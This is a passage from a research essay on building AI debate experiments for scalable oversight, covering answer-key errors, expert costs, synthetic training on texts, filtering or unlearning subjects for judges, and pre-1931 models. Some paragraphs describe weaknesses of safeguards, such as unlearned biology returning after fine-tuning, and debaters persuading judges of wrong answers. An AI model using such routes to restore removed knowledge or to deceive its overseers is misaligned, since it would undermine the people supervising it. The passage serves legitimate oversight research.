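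In a debate, a wrong answer key penalizes the judge for being right. Suppose a share *e* of two-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and the judge's true accuracy is *a*. Its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

The measured difference between two conditions is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a debate that adds 20 points appears to add 16. At 26%, it appears to add less than 10. The gap recovered doesn't change if the same keys score the blind and informed judges, because the factor cancels. These calculations assume that the errors are random, but they probably cluster in the hardest questions, where debate is supposed to help most.

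Errors in private material are harder to catch. The experts who checked GPQA's questions could use everything their field had published, but only the team that ran a company's unpublished catalyst trial knows whether somebody mislabelled a sample. If the company shares its notebooks, outside chemists can check the conclusion against them, but they can't check how the trial was run.

In some fields, experts who have seen all the evidence still disagree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) pass such cases to a larger panel and take a majority vote if the panel can't agree. A debate scored against that vote measures whether the judge reaches the majority opinion, which may be wrong.

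### What experts cost

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary, and paid experts almost $100 an hour. Rein's rough breakdown is 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert attempts. That comes to two hours, or about $200, per question, so 500 questions would cost $100,000. An experiment with an AI judge could save about half of that by dropping the human non-experts, since the blind judge takes their place. The savings would be better spent on more expert checks.

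Many questions also fail the checks. Even for school arithmetic, Zhang, Da and colleagues kept only 1,205 of 2,108 problems, though they discarded some to match the size of GSM8k's answers. Money doesn't always attract experts, either. According to Rein, the people with the most expertise usually have good jobs and don't need extra income, so researchers have to appeal to their interest in the work.

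In its audit, OpenAI calls for tasks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing, instead of tasks adapted from old code changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes this approach, with experts writing tasks about codebases they know. It has only 100 tasks, 76 of them private, and its developers chose the released ones because they were difficult for current models.

### Keeping the material secret and letting others check the result

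Running a private test on a hosted model means sending the material to the model's developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed developers don't usually train on such data, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case of a leak. If a later model does better on the problems they sent than on the reserve, it may have trained on them, though a small reserve can reveal only a large leak.

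A debate exposes more private material than a benchmark does. The developer of the debater model receives the whole notebook, and the developer of the judge model receives the passages the debaters quote. A company that owns such records might refuse to share them on these terms. Experimenters can run open-weight models on their own computers, but they may have to accept weaker debaters. If they use hosted models instead, they need a contract that forbids training on the material.

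Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment. Scale can't release the startup code for legal reasons, so outsiders can't audit those tasks as OpenAI audited the public ones. If 30% of the private tasks are also broken, only Scale and its partners can find out.

Some material can be kept secret temporarily. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three independently developed open models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 if that came first. An experimenter can also publish a hash of the secret files beforehand, a short code computed from their contents. When the files are released, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed them. *AusClinBench* lists the lack of a published hash among its limitations. Until the release, the experimenters could run other groups' judges on the material, though those groups would have to trust the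 results.

### How closely this resembles real supervision

Of the designs so far, using private records comes closest to the situation of an expert supervisor. A research director who oversees an AI system knows the field but hasn't read last night's results. The evidence is also realistically untidy, since the notebooks may include an interrupted run, a contaminated sample and different conclusions from two chemists.

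The resemblance is weaker for a supervisor who lacks the expertise. A judge that can't see the notebooks or a new paper still knows general chemistry, so experimenters would have to remove chemistry from its training to make it resemble a layperson.

The available material also comes from few places. GPQA covers three sciences, and the 18 startups in SWE-bench Pro were those willing to sell their code. Tasks from the same company tend to be easy or hard together. Scale found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some codebases, while certain models solved more than half from others. With 276 independent tasks, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about six points. A correlation of just 0.1 between results from the same company would raise it to about nine. Using five tasks from each of 55 companies would bring it down to seven, but 37 more companies would have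 to agree to sell their code.

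## Training one model to know a subject and another not to

An experimenter has to control what the models learn in training to give a judge a layperson's knowledge of chemistry, or to give debaters expertise that doesn't depend on a text in their prompt. Nobody appears to have published a debate or sandwiching experiment that does this, but researchers have built suitable models for other purposes, such as teaching a model a small collection of documents or keeping dangerous biology out of freely downloadable models.

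### Turning a few texts into expertise

Llama 3 8B's score fell when Yang and colleagues trained it on the QuALITY texts, the obvious way to make it an expert on them. They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on so little text, in such a narrow range of styles, may damage the model's general command of English. The texts also express each fact in few ways, and a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is.

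Their method, synthetic continued pretraining, first expands the texts into a much larger and more varied collection. The program that does this, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a text and lists its important people, places, objects and ideas. For the lighthouse story, these might include Orla, her brother, the logbook, the duty roster and the wreck.
2. GPT-4 Turbo then gets the text again with two or three items from the list, and explains how they are related. One document might discuss Orla and the roster, and another the brother, the logbook and the wreck.

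This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new text twice, mixing in ordinary web text to preserve what the model had already learned. Its accuracy on the four-option questions, answered without the texts, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on repeated paraphrases of the texts improved accuracy much less.

EntiGraph adds no new facts, so Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model to explain the improvement. In the lighthouse story, one sentence may link the brother to the roster and another may link the roster to the night of the wreck. A model trained on both sentences may learn the two links without connecting the brother to the wreck, whereas EntiGraph writes this connection out. After *t* rounds of generation, the share of all possible relations that the model knows is roughly

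$$A(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1-a_k)^t\right),$$

where *p* is the share stated in the source and *C* is the share that a reader could work out by combining statements. Some of these relations turn up more often than others, so the formula sorts them into groups: *μ*<sub>k</sub> is the proportion in group *k*, and *a*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that one round writes out a given relation from that group. A curve of this shape fits the measured accuracy closely. It levels off eventually, because no amount of generated text can teach what the source doesn't imply.

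Yang and colleagues report that training gave the model 80% of the improvement it got when a search system put relevant passages in the prompt, which raised Llama 3 8B to 60.4%. That is a low benchmark, since GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole text. By the rough conversion used earlier, the trained model would score about 71% on two-option questions and the original about 60%. The trained model would reliably answer only about 42% of the questions, so in most debates both sides would be guessing.

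### A debate between versions of one model

The trained model and the original could still be used in a new kind of debate experiment, with two copies of the trained model as debaters and the original as judge. The debaters and the judge would have nearly the same general skill but different knowledge.

In the dispute about Orla, the honest debater may remember that the roster put her brother on watch, but can't prove it. Nobody has the story in their prompt, and the debaters probably can't recite it. Yang (2026) found in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that EntiGraph's documents share little wording with their sources, with matches for only 0.24% of eight-token sequences and practically no 16-token sequences. The judge therefore has to question the debaters. It might ask both debaters who was on watch and who else knew, then look for inconsistent answers. This design would test whether debate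 can work without verified quotations, which Khan and colleagues doubted.

This method also provides an informed judge, which is otherwise hard to create when the gap is in knowledge. The trained version, answering alone, has the judge's skill and the debaters' knowledge. If the judge scores 60% blind and 66% after debate, and the trained version scores 71%, debate has recovered 6 of the 11 points between the blind judge and the trained version, or about 55%. With all 4,609 questions, the margin of error on each score would be about 1.4 points, or somewhat more because many questions concern the same text.

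The two versions might still differ in skill, because one was trained on millions of words by GPT-4 Turbo and may have picked up some of its reasoning. To test this, Yang had Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the student, write the documents instead. The student improved less for the same amount of text, so a stronger teacher helps. But it isn't essential, because with 334 million tokens the student still beat the score GPT-4 Turbo got without the texts.

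An experimenter could balance any remaining difference by training one copy of the model on half of the stories and a second copy on the other half. Each copy would debate questions about its own stories and judge questions about the other's. Both would then have the same kind of training and serve equally often as debater and judge.

The models would need to be larger than Llama 3 8B. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that models of this size are poor judges, and a small debater may not be able to argue well from memory. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from training on invented documents, so these models may also make better experts.

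### How deep the new knowledge goes

A debater has to explain and defend what it knows, which is harder than choosing an answer. Yang and colleagues trained their EntiGraph model to follow instructions, then asked it to summarize texts given only the title and author. When they asked for more detail, it added more of the text's main points and only a few more false statements. A model trained on the raw texts added mostly false statements. The EntiGraph model could also compare two articles by the same journalist, though no generated document had discussed them together.

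Some of what the model learned was wrong. Yang and colleagues checked 150 generated sentences. Just over half expressed opinions or interpretations, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The debaters would share any errors the model had learned, so neither would be likely to correct the other.

FictionalQA gives more reason for doubt, since training on it helped the model with questions about events it had never read about almost as much as with questions about events it had. Models trained on plain lists of facts came close to memorizing them, yet improved less on the questions than models trained on news articles, blog posts and other varied documents.

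Experimenters should therefore also test the expert on texts left out of its training. If its score rises as much on those as on the texts it was trained on, it has learned the style of the questions rather than the content of the texts. The summaries suggest that Yang and colleagues' model learned real content, because it couldn't have produced an article's main points just by knowing the style.

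Technical knowledge may be harder to teach this way. On exam questions from Coursera courses in subjects such as machine learning, EntiGraph raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 53.9%. But the source was also much smaller, with 15 lecture transcripts, which may explain the smaller gain.

### Filtering a subject out of the judge's training data

Experimenters can also create the gap by keeping the judge from learning the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that might help someone make a weapon out of their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total, while a gentler version used a classifier to keep harmless ones. The filtering added less than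 1% to the total computation.

| Training data | Removed subject, choosing among four options | Removed subject, rating each answer separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Chance is 25% on both tests of the removed subject. The filtered models scored above chance only when they could compare the options, which suggests that they used clues in the wording. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, but some clues probably remained.

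The filtered models still did well on questions about biology abstracts when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This ability to use information in the prompt is a weakness in a safeguard against misuse, but a judge needs it to learn anything from a debate.

The models' ignorance also did not change when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, and they still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 training steps on papers about it. Experimenters could therefore probably train such a judge on debates without restoring the missing knowledge, whereas fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of books it has memorized.

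But the unfiltered model would be a poor expert. Its 43% accuracy corresponds to about 62% on questions with two options, compared with 56% for the better of the filtered models in the table. O'Brien and colleagues also did not train their models to hold conversations.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A gap in medical knowledge is closer to the usual picture of a layperson and an expert. Their filter removed individual words and phrases, so a document that mentioned medicine in passing lost only the medical parts. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

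The filter worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth.

Such a model may know too little to be a useful judge. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, a mistake most laypeople wouldn't make. A judge that makes such basic errors could hardly follow two doctors arguing about a treatment. Rathi and Radford also tried a milder filter, which let the model read medical words as context but did not train it to predict them. This might leave it with some idea of how people use those words. Another option is to keep newspapers and school textbooks and remove only specialist material. Both ideas need testing in debates.

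Filtering is expensive because each subject requires training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 15 trillion used for leading open models by 2024. A judge built this way would therefore be much less capable than models already in use.

### Unlearning and the return of knowledge

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts with a finished model and trains it to lose a subject. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that text on that subject produces a random pattern of internal activity, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activity for the unwanted subject away from its original pattern. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, circuit breaking lowered scores on the unwanted subject slightly more than filtering did, with a similarly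 small effect on general ability.

But much of the knowledge remains in the model. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU needed only one thirteenth as much text as the filtered model to reach that level. Circuit breaking failed even without relevant text, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia. Training a judge on debates about history might therefore restore knowledge of biology that it had unlearned.

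Circuit breaking also made models do badly on biology questions even when they were given the answer, which rules it out for judges. A judge like this would ignore good evidence from the debaters, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that debate had failed.

Rathi and Radford mention a compromise, which is to train a new model from scratch to imitate one that has undergone unlearning. This matched training on filtered data in earlier work, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters.

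Training a judge on false information is also unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the filtered models' training data. This often raised the models' scores on the removed subject. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. An experimenter who wants a judge to hold false beliefs, rather than role-play them as in Carro and colleagues' study, would need a better method.

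### Judges trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date removes every later development at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computing.

These two models are the closest thing to a ready-made judge and debater. The debate question might be whether the first transistor, built in 1947, used germanium or silicon. The twin's training data may cover this transistor, while talkie's can cover both elements but should contain nothing about transistors. The twin still needs preparation, because talkie-lm's release page, *talkie 13b*, offers it only as a base model, which continues text but isn't trained for conversation.

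The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse overall, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcriptions explain part of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on machine transcriptions of old pages reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

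*A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and compares it with other models. In the table, the science scores are for base models and the recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions. An event counts as recalled only if the model gives the right year and adds correct information.

| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | Easy school science questions | Events before cutoff recalled | Later events recalled |
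|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | not tested | not tested |

Talkie scores only slightly higher on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Part of the difference between old and modern models comes from style. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older English, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Debaters facing a judge from 1913 should therefore write in the English of that period.

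The last column is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. TypewriterLM recalled only 6% of the events it could have read about, so it would probably fail to recall most later events even if they had leaked into its training data. Under a looser standard that ignores the year, it recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. Assuming both were equally easy to recall once learned, it had learned about 3% of the later ones. The same calculation for talkie gives about 2%.

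Later material has certainly leaked into some models. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library data listed some journals under the year of their first issue, which let later volumes into the training data. Tests of the model may miss such material. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books meant to date from before 1840. A check of the books found later material that none of the tests on the model revealed.

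Training a model to converse can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version of talkie began to answer in the style of internet lists. TypewriterLM's developers took its practice answers from old documents and allowed almost no words from outside the source passage.

A later cutoff would leave the judge with more modern knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so an early version could judge debates between later ones. But the small models of this kind that Qian and colleagues tested had too little knowledge to be useful debaters.

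In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger historical model, comparable to GPT-3, that summer. They estimated that more than a trillion tokens of old text were available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a judge might follow a debate fairly well, but it would be far less capable than the models that developers want to supervise.

### What the debaters have learned from people

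A judge may know too much because it has read the answers, and debaters can have a similar problem. Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on weaker models' labels, noted that the strong models had probably seen people answer similar questions in pretraining. A future superhuman model may know things that nobody has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

Today's experiments may make honest debate look easier than it will be, because the honest debater can repeat arguments that people have already refined for other people. In a debate about medicine, for example, it may have read hundreds of explanations of why a treatment works and why a common objection to it is wrong. An AI that had discovered the treatment itself would have to invent the explanation. EntiGraph makes this problem worse because its documents explain the connections that an expert would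 otherwise have to find.

For a harder test, an experimenter could train the debaters on results without explanations. For example, the debaters might learn to predict which catalyst works best from thousands of laboratory records. Before the debate, the experimenter would check their predictions on reactions they had not seen. The debaters would then know the answer without having read an argument for it, and the judge would have to decide whether the reasons they came up with were good.

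### How far the results would carry

This design comes closest to a true knowledge gap. A model that has never read about medicine lacks the concepts as well as the latest facts, while the debaters know the subject from training, as a human specialist does. Results should apply best to a layperson questioning specialists about established knowledge, such as a patient deciding between two treatments.

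The main obstacle is model quality. If debate fails to help a small filtered judge, the cause may be that the judge lacks medical knowledge or that it can't follow any debate. An experimenter could tell these causes apart by having the same judge hear debates about short stories hidden from it. If debate helps with the stories but not with medicine, the missing knowledge is the more likely cause.

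A success would also need checking, because a debater that has learned little about a subject may find it hard to invent a convincing case for the wrong answer. That would make the honest side look stronger than it would against a real expert. Experimenters should measure how often a consultant arguing for the wrong answer convinces the judge, as Michael and colleagues did when they found GPT-4 much less deceptive than people.

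Leading developers are in the best position to run a realistic version of this experiment. Several already filter dangerous material out of their training data, though O'Brien and colleagues note that none has published precise details. A developer could train filtered and unfiltered versions of a capable model, then use the filtered version as the judge and the unfiltered one as the debaters. It would have to choose a harmless subject for the filter, which would mean paying for a large training run mainly for the experiment.
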